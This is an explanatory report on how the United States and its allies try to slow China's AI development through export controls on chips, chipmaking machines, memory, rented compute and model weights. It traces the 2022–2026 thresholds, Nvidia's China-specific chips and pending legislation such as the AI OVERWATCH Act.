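# Technical controls to slow a rival's AI development: chips, computing power, model weights and the risk of escalation

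## What would have to be restricted to slow a rival's AI?

A government can try to slow another country's work on artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting what developers build it from: computer chips, the machines that make chips, rented computing power, finished models and the answers that stronger models give. The main example is US export controls on China. An export control is a law that requires government permission, called a licence, before certain goods, software or knowledge go to certain places or people. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, limited the sale to China of advanced computing chips and of equipment for making them. It has revised the limits many times since, mostly to widen them.

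### Why governments fix on compute

A frontier model is among the most generally capable AI models at a given time. Its makers need data (text, code, images), algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), skilled people, and compute (the processing capacity to train and run the model). During training, thousands of chips process the data for weeks or months and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until its predictions are good. Running the finished model for users takes more compute, as do the experiments that lead to the next one.

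Most of these inputs are hard to withhold from China. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis of the US controls by the think tank American Action Forum, lists data, skilled people and manufacturing capacity among China's existing advantages. Algorithms spread through published papers and through people who change jobs. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model roughly matched o1, from the US developer OpenAI, a little over four months after o1 came out. Many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's answers or through informal talk in Silicon Valley.

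Compute is different because it is physical. Somebody has to manufacture, ship, install and power the chips, and very few firms can make them.

Better algorithms do reduce the advantage. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model after three halvings, or two years. This rough calculation leaves out copying, which would shorten the delay, and any progress the leader makes in those two years. But its general conclusion is right. A shortage of compute can postpone a given capability, and it keeps a rival behind only while the shortage lasts.

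### Who holds it

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a data-centre chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google held about 5 million at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, which Epoch puts slightly higher than Stanford does. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

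China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts by location instead and finds that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts everything Chinese developers can use, including rented and smuggled chips, and estimates their share at about an eighth of the world total. This last measure is the hardest to estimate but the most useful for judging a restriction, since a developer can train a model on rented chips as well as on its own.

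The supply chain is even more concentrated further up. According to the American Action Forum, chips from three US designers made up 96% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025: Nvidia 67%, Google 18% and Amazon 11%. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on machines from a handful of suppliers, and the five largest are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The United States had 41% of the market for chipmaking machines in 2024, measured by value added, while its allies in Europe and Japan had 24% each, or 48% together.

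### From the machine to the answer

A restriction can fall at any of several points between the chip factory and the person who types a question.

The first thing a government could restrict is the machine used to make the chips. It can ban sales of the machine, or ban engineers from servicing those already delivered. A factory can't make the chips without the machine, so the effect is large, though it takes years to appear.

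The next possible target is the chip. A designer such as Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The finished processor is packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. A government can therefore restrict the sale of finished chips, the sale of HBM, and the foundry's work for designers in the rival country. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to certain HBM and more kinds of chipmaking machines.

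Chips then go into data centres, whose owners often rent them out over a network. A Chinese company can therefore train a model in Malaysia without importing any chips. To prevent this, a government would have to place legal obligations on the data-centre operator, who knows or can find out who the customer is. A government that wanted to limit particular training runs would also need either reports from the operator or a function inside the chip that records how its owner uses it.

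The trained model is a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model, so the available controls are a ban on exporting the file and security against theft. Neither control works for an open-weight model, because its developer has already let anyone download it. The last thing to restrict is access to the model's answers, which a rival can collect in bulk and use to train its own model, a technique called distillation. To prevent this, the developer has to identify the rival among its customers and refuse to serve it.

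Enforcement takes more work further along this chain, which runs from chipmaking machines to the text that models produce. Five companies dominate the supply of the machines, while a popular model has millions of users, and text is far easier to copy than a machine the size of a bus. But restrictions later in the chain can take effect faster, since a developer can close a user's account in a minute.

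The table shows the status of each measure in the American case. Several entries depend on the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December 2026, before either chamber had voted on it.

| Target of the restriction | Who must enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | BIS; the Dutch and Japanese governments for their own firms | In force; the defence bill would press allies to restrict more |
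| High-bandwidth memory | BIS | In force since December 2024 |
| Foundry work for Chinese chip designers | BIS, through foundries and packaging firms | In force; BIS tightened it on 19 November 2026 |
| Finished AI chips | BIS and exporters | In force; since January 2026 BIS reviews some chips case by case |
| Rented compute | BIS, through data-centre operators | In force since 19 November 2026, above a size threshold |
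| Whereabouts of sold chips | Chip sellers | The defence bill would require tracking |
| Weights of closed models | BIS and developers | No specific control; BIS rescinded its rule on 19 November 2026 |
| Access to models and their answers | Developers | Commerce restricted two models in June 2026; access returned on 1 July |

The US defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). McGuire says it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The bill's section on chipmaking machines, the MATCH Act, is less strict than its sponsors first proposed.

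In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, as part of a scheme that sorted the world into three tiers of access to chips. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and formally withdrew most of it eighteen months later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains. In between, the government restricted foreign access to two models from the US developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the restrictions lasted from 12 June to 1 July.

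### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Before shipping, a seller has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Any of these four facts can mean that the seller needs a licence.

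The simplest trigger for restrictions is location. The strictest chip rules apply to countries under a US arms embargo, a list known as Group D:5 that includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also add countries through which it suspects buyers are passing chips on. In November 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered customers. A Chinese company can't avoid the rules by taking delivery elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that its foreign subsidiaries also need a licence, as they have since November 2023.

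Whether a seller gets a required export licence depends partly on which review policy BIS applies. For many items bound for China, BIS applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application individually. Officials can therefore greatly change what reaches China without changing the list of controlled goods, as they did in January 2026 by moving some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

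The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them with the items each listing covers. A listed company can get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS published a rule that would automatically apply the same restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

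These controls would have little reach if they covered only goods made in America, because the chips come from Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign goods made with US technology. Suppose a Chinese firm designs a chip and pays a Taiwanese foundry to make it. Even if the chip never enters the United States, BIS can require a licence before the foundry hands it over, because the foundry uses American machines. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law bulletin, describes BIS applying the rule this way in October 2023 to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. The rule gives the United States much more control than its 41% share of the machine market would on its own. It also means giving orders to companies in allied countries, and Carnegie Endowment's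 *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that using it broadly would be diplomatically and strategically risky.

### Measuring a chip

To write rules about "advanced" chips, BIS needs a number. Since Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the main one has been total processing performance (TPP): the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

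1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts low- and high-precision arithmetic on one scale. The H100 does about half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones, but the bit length is twice as large, so the product is about the same.

The licensing policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed in January covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. The November 2026 rule on rented compute applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. However, TPP is a poor guide to how well a chip performs in practice, because it leaves out memory speed and the quality of the software and of the links between chips. The January policy sets a separate ceiling for memory speed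 of 6,500 gigabytes a second.

### Three different aims

People who defend these controls often don't distinguish between three purposes: delaying the rival, denying it military uses of AI, and widening one's own lead. These purposes can call for different rules.

How much controls delay a rival depends on the country's total compute, regardless of who holds it, so every chip sold to a Chinese cloud company undermines the policy, even if the customer is innocent. The American Action Forum thinks delay is the most policymakers should expect, citing a Cold War precedent. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The controls slowed their adversaries' technical development but did not prevent them from acquiring the technology. CoCom was a joint effort, whereas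 US chip controls have often been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, which lets foreign suppliers fill the gap.

Restrictions meant to deny military use have to target who uses the chips, because capping the quantity does little. An army does not necessarily need a frontier model, and 760 H100s are too few to train one competitively but plenty to run smaller systems that sort satellite images or look for flaws in software. Inspecting the buyer might do more. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of several chip bills before Congress in 2026, would require the government to verify that recipients do not support threatening military or surveillance activities. But chips are easy to share, and a civilian company can give an army a finished model without moving any hardware.

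A lead is the gap between two countries, so a government can widen it by building faster at home without restricting the rival. Restrictions can also unintentionally shrink the lead if they deprive the government's own companies of sales revenue that would have funded research. Advocates of selling chips under conditions rely on this argument. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain US "technological superiority", the same goal that supporters of a ban invoke. The two sides disagree about whether revenue and foreign customers add more to the American lead than the chips add to China's capacity.

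A government may also restrict chips as leverage, so that it can trade access for something else, according to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis. That works only if it is prepared to lift the restriction when the other side meets its terms, which a government trying to delay a rival would not want to do.

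## How do limits on chip sales work?

A limit on chip sales has to set a technical threshold, and chip designers can make products that fall just below it. Twice after October 2022, BIS set a threshold, Nvidia designed a chip that fell below it, and BIS changed what it measured. In January 2026, the US government changed course and offered to license some chips far above the threshold, under conditions.

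### October 2022: speed and links

Under the first rule, selling a chip to China required a licence if the chip both had a TPP, as BIS later named the measure, of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The thresholds closely matched the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time, which had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

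The thousands of chips that train a frontier model constantly exchange results, and chips with slow links sit idle waiting for data. A limit based on link speed therefore restricts chips suited to large training clusters but still allows sales of other fast chips.

But the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed one. Nvidia cut the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then also slowed the H100's links to make the H800, whose TPP of about 15,800 was more than three times the threshold. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can recover much of the loss by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that did arithmetic as fast as the best American ones.

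### October 2023: density

BIS then dropped the link-speed test and restricted any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800. A designer could still get around the rule by putting four small chips, each with a TPP of 1,700, in one package, for a total of 6,800.

To prevent this, BIS added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. The controls now also covered chips with a lower TPP if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. If the small chip in the example measured 100 square millimetres, its density would be 17, far over the limit. For the less dense of these chips, a seller could notify BIS in advance and go ahead unless BIS demanded a full licence application. A chip at this level could stay outside the controls only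 if it used a lot of silicon for little computing, which makes each operation expensive.

Nvidia accepted that expense. For the H20, its next chip for China, it took a full-size H100 die of about 814 square millimetres and switched off much of the processor. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

296 × 8 = 2,368,

or 32 points below the threshold of 2,400. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9, below the 3.2 that applies to chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

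### Why a slow chip can still be valuable

The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory, and Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast. The chip can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

Memory speed matters most when a developer runs a finished model. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. If a model has 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, an H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 could therefore be about a fifth faster for a single user. Arithmetic speed hardly limits it, because each weight takes part in only one multiplication and one addition per token. Producing 57 tokens needs about 8 trillion operations, less than 3% of what the H20 can do in a second.

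The H20 loses this advantage when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. In this example, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Long conversations make memory speed matter more again, because the chip must also read the data it has stored for each conversation.

Training depends mostly on raw speed, because it processes thousands of tokens each time the chip reads the weights. An H20 has only about 15% of the raw speed of an H100. But some training also involves running the model. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model generates huge numbers of trial answers and learns from those that score well, so a chip that is good at generating text is useful there too. A control based on TPP alone therefore restricts the first, most compute-intensive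 stage of training much more than what comes afterwards.

### The H20 stops and restarts

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speed, to China. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but did not publish a new threshold. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

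Three months later the government reversed course and said it would grant the licences. In August 2025, Nvidia and its US competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. The chip had not changed since April, so the reversal is hard to explain as a new technical judgement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to trade talks with China. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the reversal did not restore Nvidia's earlier sales.

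### The Diffusion Rule's three tiers

Controls on sales to China do little if a Chinese company can get the same chips through a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to prevent this by requiring licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and setting quotas for most of the world.

The first tier, which could buy chips without a quota, contained the United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The third tier contained Macau and the countries under arms embargoes, including China, and the presumption of denial continued for them. All other countries, including India, Switzerland, Malaysia and the Gulf states, were in the middle tier. Each could import a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, did not count towards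 the quota.

Large cloud companies could bypass the national quotas by accepting security rules and limits on where they built data centres. A company based in the first tier could place no more than a quarter of its AI compute outside that tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. The scheme was meant to make diversion to China harder and to keep the largest data centres in America and allied countries.

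The AI Diffusion Rule mostly burdened countries that had done nothing to help China. Nvidia and others objected that these countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, while supporters replied that China had too few chips of its own to export many. Neither prediction was tested, because the Commerce Department decided not to enforce the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to start.

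### January 2026: selling under conditions

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the new licensing policy as the follow-up to that announcement. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the policy, which has been in force since 15 January 2026.

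The two ceilings for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second, are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example alongside the H200. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second. This time BIS evidently started with products it was willing to license and set the ceilings to include them.

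To get the easier review, a seller must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips. It must also certify that the exports will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Taken literally, the second condition is very hard to meet when TSMC's factories are full, because almost any H200 made for China uses capacity that could have gone to something else. How much it restricts sales in practice depends largely on how strictly BIS interprets it.

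Under the volume limit, the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total that American customers have received since the product went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. There is no fixed maximum, so the quota grows with American purchases. The limit also discourages designing chips only for China, such as the H800 and H20, because a chip with no American sales has a quota of zero.

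Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips perform as the seller described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States on its way to China. If a seller ships it directly from abroad, the presumption of denial still applies. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this route lets the government charge a tariff when the chip enters the country. The tariff is 25%, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

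The remaining conditions concern the customer. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users or to weapons programmes. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks the identity of anyone who rents the chips. The seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name. Read strictly, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open-weight model trained on its H200s, since nobody can list in advance everyone who will download it.

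The Bureau of Industry and Security reserves the right to check these statements by any method it chooses, but most information about what happens inside a Chinese data centre comes from its owner. The laboratory can identify a chip before it leaves but cannot tell who is using it a year later.

### Four chips against three rules

The table compares four Nvidia chips with the successive thresholds, using approximate specifications. Some of the chips did not exist when a given rule began, so those entries show how the rule would have applied. Speeds are in gigabytes per second.

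| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Memory speed | October 2022 | October 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed | Presumption of denial | Below both ceilings, but no US sales to set a quota |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed | No licence needed | Needs a licence under the 2025 letter |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review |
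| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 and faster memory, so it is better for both training and running models. In April 2025 the government judged even the H20 too risky to sell freely. The January policy allows sales of the far more capable H200 in exchange for knowing the buyer, limiting the quantity and collecting the tariff. The B200, which has more than twice the TPP of the H200 and about 1.7 times its memory speed, is still off limits.

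### Licensed, delivered and accepted

The number of chips the United States approved for sale to China was a poor guide to how many China received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that sellers asked to export 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025 through May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

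If all the approved chips were H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, they would equal about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this is close to the total Chinese companies owned at the time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also objects to the choice of customers, because the US defence department lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. The export rules define military users separately, so a company on that list can still get a licence.

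Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but none had been delivered. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that "very few" had shipped, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

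By then a US licence was no longer enough, because China had its own import rules. In August 2026 it let in a limited number of H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's US-licensed allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. That condition is hard to reconcile with the January US rule, which eases the review only for chips going to China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted to install its other chips in Malaysia, for example, would again face a presumption of denial.

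Sales then picked up for one quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H100 and H200 generation to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping AI chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News notes that it came a day after the Commerce Department issued new export rules, which include limits on rented compute. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excludes data-centre revenue from China (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

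The policy of selling chips under conditions has had only a short trial. It added perhaps a tenth of the compute that the licences allowed. Neither the flood of chips that critics feared nor the lasting sales that supporters expected happened in its first ten months.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The executive branch can reverse any of the limits described so far, as it did with the H20. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put some of them into law and let Congress object to individual sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 in response to the H200 decision. His draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, as Roll Call (2026) reported, despite White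 House opposition.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), which Mast offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, contains a detailed version of these limits. It divides data-centre chips into two groups. "Covered" chips would need a licence and a review by Congress, and BIS would have to refuse every licence application for "restricted" chips.

The covered group keeps the October 2023 thresholds for TPP and density and adds a memory speed threshold of 1,400 gigabytes a second. The older thresholds do not cover the H20, but the new one does, because the chip's memory is almost three times as fast as the limit. The H200 is also covered. BIS would have to send Congress each application at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work and that the sale would not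 harm America's lead in total installed computing power.

The restricted group includes chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, such as the B200, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The density test would prevent Nvidia from selling a chip made from just one of the B200's two large dies. Such a chip would have a TPP of about 18,000, below the 21,000 limit, but its density would be about 22, compared with about 19 for the H200. Any chip that first goes on the market after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if it crosses the October 2023 thresholds. Over time, this would leave China with ageing chips while American buyers moved to newer ones.

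The Mast amendment would also cancel existing licences and have BIS refuse all new ones until two weeks after the government gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The June text sets no deadline for that strategy, so the freeze could last a long time. The strategy would have to address whether China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones, which is one of the main disagreements about the January policy. But the amendment would remove some licence requirements for trusted American companies building data centres abroad, provided they keep most of their compute in the United States. This would revive part of the Diffusion Rule without its national quotas.

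Congress would struggle to stop a sale. To block a licence, it would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has had a similar power over foreign arms sales for decades and has never stopped one this way. The flat ban on restricted chips would therefore constrain a president more than the review would. For covered chips, the review would mainly bring publicity and delay. The publicity could matter, because the public did not know how many chips BIS had approved until Mast released the licence figures in November.

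The 18-month ban on Blackwell sales in the December defence bill is shorter than the committee first wanted. The committee's January version set a minimum of two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). House and Senate leaders agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

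The act was not yet law on 8 December, when Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that the House could vote within days. The Senate would then have to pass the same text and the president would have to sign it. The act has a better chance of becoming law than a separate chip bill, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

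## Can a rival be kept from making its own AI chips?

A ban on chip sales achieves less over time if the buyer learns to make equally good chips at home. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore restrict sales of the machines that a Chinese factory would need, and the United States also restricts sales of memory chips and the work of foreign foundries. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, still sells a line called Ascend, and SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes processors for it. But Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and it can't build nearly as many.

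### From a layout to a processor

An AI chip starts as a layout of tens of billions of transistors, which engineers design with specialised software, mostly from American companies. A foundry builds the layout on a disc of silicon called a wafer, 300 millimetres across. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. After dozens of layers, the wafer is sliced into pieces called dies. A packaging firm then mounts the working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A memory maker builds each stack by joining several thin memory dies through thousands of metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias.

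A control works best on a step that China cannot yet do for itself, which is hardly true of etching and deposition any more. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese machines for both are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and China couldn't quickly build enough of them to replace its imported ones. China is much further from making the lithography machines it would need.

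### Why lithography is the tightest point

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the factory's process and is about 0.3 at best. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Engineers call them immersion machines because they hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their limit is 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 12 nanometres.

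Only ASML makes EUV machines. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and mirrors guide it through a vacuum because air and glass would absorb it. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China because the Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019.

Immersion machines can get below 43 nanometres by repeated patterning. For example, a factory can print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with another material and remove the originals, which leaves two lines in place of each one. Doing this once lowers the limit to about 21 nanometres, and doing it twice lowers it to about 11. The name "7-nanometre" is no longer a measurement, and chips of that generation have wires about 20 nanometres wide. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV. Nvidia's H100 belongs to the next full generation, 5-nanometre,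 for which TSMC uses EUV.

Each extra round of patterning takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, so it adds chances to ruin a die. A simple model of yield, the share of dies that work, is

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. For a die of 6.7 square centimetres, about the size of Huawei's, that means a fall in D from 0.24 to 0.14. At the earlier defect rate, a phone processor of 1.1 square centimetres would still have had a yield of 77%. AI chips suffer most from a difficult process because they are so large, although designers can rescue some damaged dies by switching off the faulty parts.

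### The American, Dutch and Japanese rules

The US rules of October 2022 required licences for machines going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They also barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence, so US toolmakers withdrew their engineers. In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 24 types of machine and three types of software to the controls, according to the law firm Cleary. The December rules also cover any stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. A fairly recent stack delivers 819 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre.

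BIS also extended its authority to foreign machines made with US technology, but it exempted exports from a list of allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and from any other country with equivalent controls. Japan and the Netherlands apply their own rules. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023. The Netherlands began to require them for ASML's newer immersion machines in September 2023 and extended the requirement to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, a year later.

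Chinese factories that make older kinds of chip can still buy some immersion machines, since a licence requirement is not a ban. Some of these machines are good enough to make advanced chips. Asia Times describes the 1980Fi, a later version of the 1980i, as a machine for chips of 7 to 16 nanometres. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers worry a Chinese company could buy machines for an older factory and later move them to an advanced one.

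China bought a lot of foreign chipmaking equipment while it could. It spent $38 billion in 2024, or 39% of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue, according to a House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*.

The Netherlands and Japan also let ASML and Tokyo Electron service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, including machines the companies could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk. Both companies station staff at the factories full time to calibrate machines and swap parts. Some experts think all the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

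ChinaTalk doubts that a servicing ban would leave the factories without engineers, because most of the engineers are Chinese and the factories could hire them directly. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and new ones usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes. Nobody has tested how long a factory could run on stockpiled and Chinese-made parts, so a servicing ban could be either a nuisance or the most damaging control.

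### The foundry's burden of proof

A Chinese chip designer doesn't need a Chinese factory if it can deceive a foreign manufacturer. In 2024, investigators found that a Huawei AI processor contained a die that TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million TSMC dies through such intermediaries.

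BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry now has to presume that any advanced chip it makes is a restricted data-centre processor, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. For other designers, the foundry or packaging firm can overcome the presumption by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This threshold is sensible because an H100 has 80 billion and a good phone processor at the time had about 20 billion. The transistor count is also harder to lie about than the chip's purpose, because a foundry can estimate it from the size of the die.

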